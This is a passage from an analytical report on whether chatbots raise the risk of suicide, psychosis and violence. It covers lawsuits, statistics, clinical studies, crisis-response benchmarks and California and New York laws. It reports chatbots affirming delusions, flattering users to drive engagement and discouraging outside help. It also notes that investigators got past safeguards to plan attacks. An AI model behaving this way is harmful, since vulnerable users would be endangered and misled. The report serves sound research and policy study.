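Eight months before the attack, OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's account over discussions of gun violence and an idea for a bombing. She kept using ChatGPT through a second account. The province alleges that the company's reviewers recommended telling the Canadian police and that its leaders refused, but no court has tested the province's claims. OpenAI's Sam Altman apologised in April 2026 for not alerting the police. The company wants Canadian courts to hear similar suits by victims and their families, because many witnesses and records are in British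 Columbia.

To win, the province would have to show that OpenAI had a duty to report what it knew and that a report would probably have prevented the deaths. It would not have to prove that ChatGPT made Van Rootselaar more violent. In its filing, the province also accuses ChatGPT of validating users in crisis.

### Encouragement and information

The labels and dashes mean the same here as for the suicide cases, with harm to others in place of self-harm.

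| Case | Urged the act | Supplied help | Affirmed the wish | Discouraged outside help | Failed to interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chail | – | Unclear | Shown in court | – | Shown in court, despite some discouragement |
| Soelberg | – | – | Alleged, for the delusion only | Alleged | Alleged |
| Texas teenager | Unclear | – | Alleged | – | – |
| Florida State University | Unclear | Alleged | – | – | – |
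| Tumbler Ridge | – | Alleged | Alleged | – | Alleged, despite refusals and referrals |

Someone who has already decided to attack may use a chatbot only for information, as earlier attackers used search engines and books. The chatbot then adds to the danger if it makes the attack easier or deadlier than those sources would have, but this does not show that it made the person want to attack. Encouragement affects the decision itself, so its effect should be judged against what the same person would have done without a chatbot.

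Dates are the most useful evidence for judging whether a chatbot encouraged someone to become violent or helped a person who already intended violence. Chail had his plan before he started using Replika, so the chatbot could at most have strengthened it. The Florida State University suits allege both encouragement and help with planning, and their outcome will depend partly on whether the gunman had decided to attack before he asked for advice. The Tumbler Ridge complaint describes a gradual change over 14 months, from violent stories to a plan. But at the start of that record, the teenager was already writing about torture and suggesting that she might be a sadist. The stories may have increased her interest in violence, or she may have already had that interest and pursued it through ChatGPT.

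### Tests with violent plans

Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, posed as ordinary users and got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the power grid, as Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*. They ran the tests in May 2026 and needed less than half a day, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026).

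This shows that determined users could get past the safeguards of four leading products, but not how often they would refuse a typical violent request or whether they would affirm the wish behind it. The replayed conversations come closer to measuring that, but the assistance figures in the table above combine violence with self-harm. A refusal rate based on single requests would also underestimate the risk from someone who keeps asking, as Van Rootselaar allegedly did.

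## Do the cases show that chatbots raise the risk?

People draw three conclusions from the reported cases: that a chatbot contributed to a particular death, that chatbots raise the overall rate of suicide or psychosis, and that they harm some users while helping others. Each needs a different kind of evidence.

To show that a chatbot contributed to a particular death, an investigator needs the complete, dated conversation and a record of the person's health and circumstances before it began. Even then, the investigator can only estimate what would have happened without the chatbot.

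To show that chatbots raise the overall rate of harm, researchers would have to compare large groups of people who differ in their chatbot use but are otherwise alike. Transcripts can't provide this comparison.

To show that chatbots harm some people and help others, researchers would have to count both groups. Suppose 1,000 people in a large population would die by suicide in a year without chatbots. With chatbots, 50 people die who would have lived, and 60 live who would have died, so total deaths fall to 990. The families of the 50 would be right to blame the chatbot, even though the company could correctly say that its product saves lives overall. Studying those 50 people's conversations would still be worthwhile, because better replies might have prevented the deaths without losing the benefit to the other 60.

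### How many deaths to expect by coincidence

Some chatbot users will die by suicide in any given week even if chatbots have no effect at all:

expected deaths per week = weekly users × yearly suicide rate ÷ 52

Among a billion users, a rate of 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year would mean about 1,700 deaths a week. Current figures imply about 2,050 a week among ChatGPT users, or 107,000 a year. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates the global suicide rate at 8.9 per 100,000 for 2021, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025).

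The true number depends on where users live. Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025) gives annual suicide rates of 4.0 per 100,000 in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region and 11.5 in Africa. The expected number would be about 920 suicides a week if every user faced the lower rate, and about 2,650 at the higher rate. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that ChatGPT has grown fastest in Africa and Asia in relative terms, so the mix of users is also changing.

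Other errors could make the estimate too low or too high. The global rate includes young children, who rarely die by suicide and rarely use ChatGPT, so it is too low for ChatGPT's users. The user count may be too high, because people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out. The suicide figures are also uncertain, because only 86 of 183 member states have death records good enough to use directly, according to WHO's *Suicide data*. WHO has to model the figures for the other states, which account for about 61% of suicides.

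The expected number of suicides among users also grows with the audience. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, which implies about 1,370 suicides a week. Growth alone would therefore have raised the number by half in less than a year, so a similar rise in reported cases would not show that the product had become more dangerous.

This calculation doesn't fully account for the cases described earlier, because most of the 2,050 people would never have mentioned suicide to a chatbot, whereas the lawsuits quote conversations about it. Nobody has published the more relevant number, which is how many people discuss suicide with a chatbot shortly before they die. If 5% of the 2,050 did, that would be about 100 people a week. If a tenth of those people received at least one unsafe reply, there would be more than 500 deaths a year with an alarming transcript, even if the replies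 had no effect. Both proportions are invented, but the example shows why alarming transcripts alone can't establish that chatbots raise the suicide rate.

Now suppose that lawsuits and press reports describe 40 deaths in a year. They are compatible with very different effects:

- If all 40 people would have died anyway, chatbots may have no effect, or may even prevent deaths that nobody hears about.
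- If chatbots caused those 40 deaths and no others, they raised the suicide rate among users by about 0.04%.
- If only one in 50 of the deaths that chatbots cause becomes public, there were 2,000 such deaths, and the rate rose by about 2%.

Global statistics can't yet distinguish between these possibilities, because WHO's latest estimates end in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. Later figures might not help much either. The global suicide rate fell by about 1% between 2019 and 2021 for reasons unrelated to chatbots. An effect of that size among users would mean about 1,070 deaths a year, which could easily be masked by other causes of change in the rate.

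### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated what percentage of its users show signs of a crisis. The table converts the percentages into numbers of people, first for the 800 million weekly users reported at the time in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, and then for 1.2 billion users, assuming the percentages have stayed the same.

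| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

Some users belong in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026 (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*), but it does not appear to have updated these estimates for users overall.

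As with questionnaires for rare problems, a few false alarms could inflate these estimates, and OpenAI acknowledges this. If the software wrongly flagged 0.04% of users, those users would make up more than half of the 0.07% it flagged for psychosis or mania. The software could also miss people who hide their distress or express it indirectly, which would make the estimates too low. Even clinicians found the conversations hard to judge, agreeing with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were acceptable.

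If the figures are roughly right, a very large number of people in distress use ChatGPT, but that doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. WHO cites indications that for every adult who dies by suicide, more than 20 others attempt it. On that basis, at least 41,000 ChatGPT users would attempt suicide in an average week even if the product had no effect, and many more would think about it. To find out whether 1.8 million is unusually high, researchers would need the same measure for similar people who don't use chatbots.

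The quality of ChatGPT's replies could affect many people. If the replies made things worse, or better, for one in 1,000 of the 1.8 million users with suicidal signs, that would be 1,800 people a week.

### What psychiatric records show

Clinical notes can reveal cases that never reach a court or a newspaper. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, argues that reports from healthcare providers are probably the best source of representative data on harm to patients. The Danish study by Olsen and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is the largest study of this kind so far. The researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found matches for 126 patients. Chatbot use may have harmed 38 of them. The most common problems were delusions, in 11 patients, and suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in six.

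Those 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, but that is not the rate of harm, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, thinks the study found only "the tip of the iceberg", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. He attributes the rise in potentially harmful cases over time partly to staff becoming more aware of the technology. The researchers also could not know how the patients would have fared without a chatbot.

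A second search covered Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026. In *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, researchers identified 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI, and sorted them into three groups:

- 28 had what the researchers classed as AI psychosis;
- 17 had used AI without any apparent effect on their illness;
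- 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes did not record any conversations with it.

Because of the last group, a simple count of notes that mention AI would overstate the problem. Someone may believe that an AI is controlling them without ever having used one, much as earlier patients believed in influencing machines.

The researchers also classified the part AI had played, using four categories described in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). AI can be a delusion's catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object. It was most often an amplifier, in 64% of the 28 patients, which suggests that chatbots reinforced distorted ideas more often than they created them. John Torous, a psychiatrist who helped to develop the categories, told the Harvard Gazette that what clinics and emergency departments are seeing "seems very different" from press accounts.

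Of the 28 patients, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, a larger share than in the other two groups. Chatbots may be especially risky for people at this early stage, but age could explain part of the difference, because first episodes usually occur in young adults, who are the heaviest users of chatbots.

Most of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers point to that model's sycophancy. The timing is weak evidence because 56% of the study period fell after the release, so most cases would have come then even at a steady rate. Chatbot use was also growing throughout the period.

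*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors thought the chatbot was one of several factors that had affected the patient's behaviour and treatment, but not the main cause of the illness.

### People who say a chatbot helped

In the Danish notes, Olsen and colleagues also found 32 patients who seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their illness or ease loneliness. That is close to the 38 who may have been harmed, but the two numbers can't be weighed against each other, because one patient's better understanding of their symptoms doesn't cancel out another's worsened delusion.

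*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Those 30 people may have been right, but suicidal thoughts often pass on their own, and the survey had no comparison group. It also covered people who had chosen to keep using the app, and it would have missed anyone whose death a chatbot had contributed to.

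Comparing users with non-users would introduce a different bias, because many people turn to chatbots when they are already struggling. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* gives estimates of roughly 25% to 50% for the share of people who use them for mental health. People who talk to a chatbot about their feelings could therefore have a higher suicide rate than others even if the conversations lowered their risk.

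### The Los Angeles verdict

Courts have to decide cases without waiting for population studies, and they ask the narrower question of whether a product harmed a particular person. On 25 March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, known as Kaley or KGM, who had used social media compulsively since childhood. The case concerned feeds, not chatbots, but it was among the first in which jurors had to decide whether a product designed to hold attention had damaged someone's mental health.

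The jury found that the companies knew, or should have known, that their platforms were dangerous to minors and failed to give adequate warning, as Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*. Jurors awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. The judge had the final say over the amount. Google planned to appeal and Meta was considering its options, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

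Defence lawyers blamed other causes, pointing to medical records of emotional and physical abuse at home. They also argued that none of Kaley's therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube's data showed that she had watched its short-video feed for only about a minute a day on average.

Her lawyers had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm. An injury can have several such factors, so a jury could believe everything the defence said about her home life and still find the companies liable. Jurors in a civil case also need only think a claim more likely true than not. Nine of the 12 had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies.

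Population data can inform a decision like this, but seldom settle it. In the simplest case, where a product adds some cases and prevents none:

share of users' cases due to the product = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

The relative risk is the rate among users divided by the rate the same people would have had without the product. If a chatbot raised the suicide rate among its users by 10%, the relative risk would be 1.1, and the chatbot would account for about 9% of their suicides. It would probably not be responsible for a randomly chosen case, but across a billion users it would cause thousands of deaths. It would account for half of the suicides only if it doubled the rate. Evidence about an individual, such as a change in behaviour that closely followed certain messages, can make the chatbot's responsibility much more likely in that case than in the average one.

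The verdict is weak scientific evidence. It concerns one person, and each side chose its own witnesses. The case was a bellwether, a test case meant to guide the resolution of some 2,000 others, and Kaley was not randomly selected from among users. The jurors also had to disregard the content of the posts and videos she saw, because US law shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so they judged features such as endless scroll and autoplay. In most of the chatbot cases, by contrast, the main dispute is about the content of the replies, which the company's own model wrote.

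The trial put internal documents on the public record. One showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Such documents can reveal what a company measured and knew, so they are useful for premise 1 whatever the jury decides.

### Nine states against OpenAI

State governments are now bringing similar claims about chatbots. Several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026), and Florida sued the company that month. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits in state courts.

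The main allegation in the October suits is that OpenAI described its products as safe when they were harmful, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that ChatGPT has promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, encouraged delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They say its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion are meant to increase engagement and make users dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and raise concerns about AI agents that commit computer crimes.

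OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The alleged incidents may all predate August 2026, when the company introduced a version for teenagers. The states answer that the current version may be no less dangerous.

No court has decided whether these allegations are true. The October complaints share lawyers and contain long identical passages, so the eight suits are not eight separate investigations. Even a victory for the states might not show that chatbots raise the risk, since a company can mislead customers about safety without its product raising the suicide rate. These cases could also end without a verdict, as the states' trial against Meta did in August when the two sides settled for $18 billion.

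### Studies that could settle the matter

Suicide is so rare that even an enormous trial could miss a real effect. For a rare outcome, the rule of thumb for the size of a trial becomes:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ (yearly rate × (proportional change)²)

Researchers would have to follow about 18 million people in each group for a year to detect a 10% change in a suicide rate of 8.9 per 100,000. To detect a 1% change, they would need 1.8 billion per group, which is more people than use ChatGPT. If suicide attempts are 20 times as common as deaths, detecting a 10% change in attempts would require about 900,000 people per group. A large chatbot company already has enough users for a study of that size, which no university could recruit.

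A company could run such a trial by staggering a safety update. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If it had given its next such update to a random half of users four weeks early, researchers could have compared hospital treatment for suicide attempts in the two groups. Four weeks is a thirteenth of a year, so they would have needed about 12 million people per group. Companies often release updates gradually, though delaying a safety improvement for a trial would require an ethics board's approval. The trial would measure the effect of better replies but not the effect of having a chatbot.

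Outside researchers would need access to medical records and death registers matched to users' accounts, with the users' consent or under strict legal safeguards. There is some precedent for a company sharing its data. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes how OpenAI and MIT paired an analysis of platform data with the month-long trial discussed earlier. That study measured loneliness and dependence, but not hospital admissions or deaths.

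Smaller studies could examine whether heavy chatbot use comes before a crisis or results from it. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford are studying patients' chat logs to find out. Sarma, one of the UCSF researchers, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The researchers could compare the week before a patient's breakdown with earlier weeks in the same patient's life, which would rule out fixed differences between people, such as family history, as the explanation. They would also need to know what else was happening, because a job loss, for example, could have led to both the breakdown and the late-night conversations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* recommends following how users change over days or weeks, because the risk seldom appears in a single exchange.

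Hospitals could begin more cheaply by asking about chatbot use whenever they treat a patient for a first episode of psychosis or a suicide attempt, and asking patients of similar age with unrelated conditions the same questions. This would correct the main weakness of the Danish and Vanderbilt searches, which depended on what staff happened to write down.

Chatbot companies could publish several things without waiting for a trial:

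- monthly estimates of users in crisis, by age group and country, with the rate of false alarms;
- the share of unsafe replies in a random sample of risky conversations;
- the dates of changes to models and safety rules, so that researchers can look for effects in hospital records.

Human reviewers at OpenAI already read some of the most worrying conversations, but the team is tiny and can't keep up, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. A random sample of a few thousand conversations would be enough to estimate how often replies are unsafe, but linking those replies to harm would still require the staggered trial. If attempts fell in the group that received the safer replies first, the older replies had been contributing to them. If a trial large enough to detect a 10% change found no difference, the update probably changed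 attempts by less than 10%.

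## Safeguards in products and in law

No trial has yet linked safer chatbot replies to fewer suicide attempts, so the evidence on safeguards comes from outcomes that are easier to measure. These include what a chatbot writes to a simulated user in crisis and how many minutes people spend on an app. Researchers have tested crisis replies extensively, and at least one good trial has tested limits on use. Legislators have also relied on notices and reminders, for which there is much less evidence.

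### Changing how the model replies

OpenAI's October 2025 update is the best-documented attempt to improve a chatbot's replies to people in distress. With advice from mental health experts, OpenAI trained its model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards professional care. It also improved users' access to crisis lines and began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

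The company published test results for the versions before and after the update. The table shows the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards.

| Type of conversation | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Stated intention to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% |

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are not typical of ordinary use. Choosing such cases also exaggerates the improvement, because the old model would probably have done better on a second attempt, as GPT-4o did with the replayed delusional conversations.

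Four comparisons suggest that the update removed roughly half to two-thirds of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm, though OpenAI produced all four figures. In the table, these replies fell from 12.6% to 6.7%, a reduction of 47%. The Decoder reports a test in which satisfactory replies rose from 77% to 91%, so failures fell by about 61%. The reduction was 52% in a comparison with GPT-4o on difficult cases, according to The Star (2025), and OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in real conversations.

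A model that judges each message separately can miss danger that builds up slowly. Someone might write on Monday about giving away their belongings and on Thursday ask for help with a farewell letter. OpenAI has introduced safety summaries, which are notes that carry relevant warning signs through a conversation and into later ones. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long to keep using it. The summaries address the weakness in long conversations that OpenAI acknowledged in 2025, but they require the company to keep notes on some of the most private things its users write.

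Reducing sycophancy could also help people who are not in crisis, judging by the trials of flattering chatbots described earlier. But many participants preferred the flattering version, so a company that reduces flattery may lose some users to a competitor that doesn't.

### Independent tests of crisis replies

Older safety tests mostly checked whether a model refused a harmful request. For a person in crisis, a refusal can be a poor reply, because it may discourage them from seeking help. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, a test from the company Scale AI, instead scored how much support each reply gave. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages for 718 conversations, and decided what a good reply to each should contain and how much each element mattered:

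score = weight of the elements present in the reply ÷ total weight of all the elements

Suppose that recognising the danger is worth 20 points, calming the person 15, giving a suitable crisis line 15 and avoiding a lecture 10. A warm, perceptive reply that earns every other point but leaves out the crisis line scores 45 out of 60, or 75%.

That would be slightly above average. The median score among 25 models was 71.4%, and the best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. The clinicians' reference answers scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the scoring criteria when they revised them. Meta owns a large stake in Scale AI, which is a reason for caution about the ranking. The ranking barely changed when a different panel of AI models did the scoring, but it was sensitive to reply length.

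Most models avoided doing harm but often failed to give enough help. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content and 98.2% of those for avoiding moralising, but 70.3% of those for directing people to help and 46.0% of those for calming the situation. In 35.3% of conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one recommended step towards help. The model failed to offer any route to another person in only 5.5% of the conversations with a missed step, or about 2% of all those where it fully recognised the crisis.

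Companion apps did much worse than most general assistants in a second test. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by employees of a Singapore government agency, tested the public versions of six products between May and July 2026. A language model played six characters, from teenagers to an elderly widow, who had suicidal thoughts or were planning suicide. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked the 960 conversations for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as discouraging professional care or helping with a plan.

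| Product | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.ai, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.ai, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.ai, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps also covered referrals to crisis help far less often than the general assistants (5.4% compared with 82.9%). When the simulated user moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan, GPT-5.5 improved, while the share of Grok's conversations with five or more harmful instances rose from 65% to 100%. Recognising danger again did not ensure a safe response. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations, and companion apps often responded kindly while reinforcing the user's hopelessness.

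The exact percentages are less certain than the gap between products. One message can count as several instances of harm, so a conversation might reach five instances within a few replies. Six experts approved the definitions of harmful behaviour, but they were applied by a single AI model from the same company as one of the best-performing products. Liao and colleagues can't tell whether the apps' instructions, training or other design choices caused the failures.

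*AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer, cites a study in which few of six leading models consistently gave practical support or kept the conversation open. It also cites a test in which an open-source model became less likely to invite further conversation as the signs of suicide risk increased, the opposite of what clinicians recommend. According to another review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, models have become much better at responding to direct statements such as "I want to end it", but teenagers often hint instead. In one test, 44% of a chatbot's replies to an invented 13-year-old contained harmful content.

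### Handing the conversation to a person

If a product only shows a crisis-line number, the user has to decide whether to call. A company can instead offer a button that connects the user directly, alert a parent, pass the conversation to a human reviewer or call the police. Each of these steps may reach someone who would not have asked for help, but those later in the list take more control away from the user and reveal more of what they wrote.

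In August 2025, OpenAI said it might tell the police about an imminent threat to other people, but was not reporting cases of self-harm, out of respect for privacy. Another reason not to report these cases is that some people will stop mentioning suicide if they expect it to bring police to their door. But if a company never contacts anyone, it may be the only one that knows about an emergency, as several families have alleged.

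Software is also less reliable in the cases where this decision is hardest. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, found that chatbots' assessments matched experts' reasonably well when the risk was very low or very high, but not in between. A company that set its alerts to catch most people at intermediate risk would therefore send many unnecessary alerts. An unnecessary alert could reveal a teenager's private worry to a parent who is partly the cause of it.

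### Reminders, limits and friction

Measures that limit use work in different ways. A reminder gives people a chance to stop, friction makes continuing slightly harder, and a limit ends the session. Limits that people set for themselves can help those with a self-control problem without restricting those who are happy with their use.

The strongest evidence concerns limits that people set for themselves. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, such limits reduced use by 16%, and most of the effect lasted for the full 12 weeks.

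Some tools target only the use that people regret. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) reports that MyTime, a scheduling tool, cut by 21% the time participants spent on apps they considered a poor use of their time, and left their use of other apps unchanged. For compulsive use, this is better than an equal cut in all screen time, because it gives people more of what they say they want. *BONSAI* also describes OneSec, which makes people wait before a chosen app opens. The delay interrupts the habit of opening an app without thinking, but has no effect once the app is open.

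There is no evidence of this quality for break reminders in chatbots. ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions, but OpenAI has not published a comparison with users who receive no reminders. Adding friction has a little more support. In Chai's tests, a short delay before each reply shortened conversations, although the company did not ask whether users welcomed this.

The timing of a reminder can matter more than its wording. California and New York both set the interval for reminders at three hours of continuous use. A person who spends Character.ai's average of 80 minutes a day would never see such a reminder, and neither would someone who talks to a chatbot for five hours a day in sessions of two hours or less.

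### Feeds that users steer

Time limits do not change what a feed shows. Bonsai, the system that El Malki and colleagues built for the social network Bluesky, lets people describe in ordinary words the feed they want. It then works in four stages:

1. A language model turns the description into a list of possible sources and rules about what to include or leave out.
2. The system collects posts from those sources.
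3. A language model scores each post against the user's stated wishes.
4. The system ranks the posts by relevance, recency and popularity, in the balance the user has chosen.

Users can inspect and change the settings at each stage. The woodworker from the earlier example could ask to see her friends' projects and no political arguments, and she would not see more politics after a heated reply to a politician.

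Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai over several weeks. They found new material, filtered out irrelevant or hostile posts and felt more in control, but some found building a feed tiring. Participants suggested combining such feeds with engagement-based ones. The study had no control group, so whether such feeds reduce unwanted use remains untested. People might even spend more time on a feed that gives them exactly what they ask for, though they might regret that time less.

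Few people may bother to use such controls. Sora also let users tell its algorithm what they wanted to see, and Bluesky already had tools for building custom feeds, but El Malki and colleagues note that such tools tend to remain niche. If one user in 20 changes the default and that person's unwanted use falls by a fifth, average unwanted use across all users falls by only 1%. Better defaults would reach everyone, but the company rather than the user would decide what makes a feed better.

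### Age checks and versions for teenagers

Many safeguards apply only to minors, so they depend on knowing who is a minor. Users can easily enter a false date of birth. Age-prediction software estimates age from how someone uses an account, while stronger checks use a selfie or an identity document. According to TestingCatalog (2026), OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026, and adults mistakenly placed in the under-18 version can restore full access with a selfie check run by an outside company.

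Any such system has to trade off missing minors against wrongly restricting adults. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and that the software identifies 90% of the minors but also flags 5% of the adults. It will put 90 minors and 45 adults in the restricted version and leave ten minors in the adult one. A stricter setting might identify 95% of the minors but flag 10% of the adults. That would halve the number of missed minors to five but double the number of wrongly restricted adults to 90, all of whom would have to prove their age or accept the restrictions. The core of the privacy objection is that a rule written for children leads a company to collect faces or documents from adults.

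OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a restricted version of its chatbot, on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the system automatically places users in this version if it judges them to be under 18 or if they give an age between 13 and 17. The chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It reminds teenagers to take breaks, and parents who have linked their accounts can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. OpenAI has also begun to publish test results for under-18 users, but the launch announcement contains no error rate for age prediction and no data on whether teenagers use the product less compulsively. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) notes that age prediction and automated protections still have limits. A teenager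 can borrow an adult's account or switch to another chatbot.

Parental controls, which ChatGPT has offered since September 2025, work only if a parent knows about the product and links the accounts. The parents of the teenagers in the lawsuits mostly did not know what their children were writing. Automatic protections also cover children whose parents never open the settings.

Character.ai went further. In late November 2025, after several weeks of shrinking daily limits, it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters and offered them other ways to create stories and videos. The chatbots' performance in the crisis tests is a strong reason to keep minors away from them, but some teenagers may have lost something they relied on. The Reddit accounts of chatbot addiction suggest that people do better when they replace the chatbot with a similar activity than when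 they only delete it. A ban can also send people to a less careful competitor. To judge the ban's effect, researchers would need to follow the teenagers who had to leave as well as count closed accounts.

### State laws in California and New York

New York's first law on companion chatbots, now Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The law requires these chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users of any age to crisis services. They must also state that they are not human when a conversation starts, though they need not do so more than once a day. If the conversation continues, they must repeat the statement every three hours. Breaking the law can cost a company up to $15,000 a day.

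AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) defines AI companions narrowly, as systems that simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so the definition may not cover ChatGPT, even when someone uses it as a friend.

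California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Perkins Coie, *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*). It requires operators to have a crisis protocol for users of all ages and, by default, to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The law defines companion chatbots to include systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain unsure whether this definition covers general-purpose products.

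From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because detection improved, more users were in distress or the software raised more false alarms. The count also doesn't show what the chatbot wrote next, which is the main dispute in the Raine case. Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *When Compliance Is Not Safety* that a company can follow every procedure and still have a chatbot that responds badly to a crisis. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring independent tests like those described above.

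California has since moved in that direction for minors. SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, became law on 10 September 2026, and its main duties start on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies that allow minors to use a companion chatbot must:

- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed version, and submit to independent audits;
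- turn off memory of past conversations and push notifications by default;
- limit minors by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to have feelings, simulating romance, flattering excessively or discouraging breaks.

Some of these rules have more support than others. Kirk and colleagues found that a warm, relationship-seeking manner increased attachment, which gives some support for restricting it. Memory made little difference to closeness in the trials, but longer conversation histories made several models less safe when researchers replayed delusional conversations. The law refers to this danger in its conditions for giving 16- and 17-year-olds memory by default. The time limits would affect only fairly heavy users, since two hours a day is well above Character.ai's average.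 They also apply separately to each company, so a teenager could reach the limit on one company's app and continue on another company's.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, but the text of the law gives companies a choice. When a threat is credible and imminent, a company can either notify a parent whose account is linked, unless this could put the child in serious danger, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. If the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Keeping these records would help with the problem of missing transcripts, which has made past cases hard to judge.

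SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's rules for minors, including the three-hour reminder. It sets no later start date for the deletion, and most California laws take effect on the following 1 January. If the deletion does too, California will have neither the old reminder nor the new time limits for the first half of 2027.

OpenAI supported SB 1119. A separate California law from the same day has met more opposition. It requires social media companies either to stop offering under-16s features such as endless scroll and autoplay or to keep under-16s off their platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the law defines addictive features so broadly that it amounts to a social media ban for under-16s, which would cut them off from important information.

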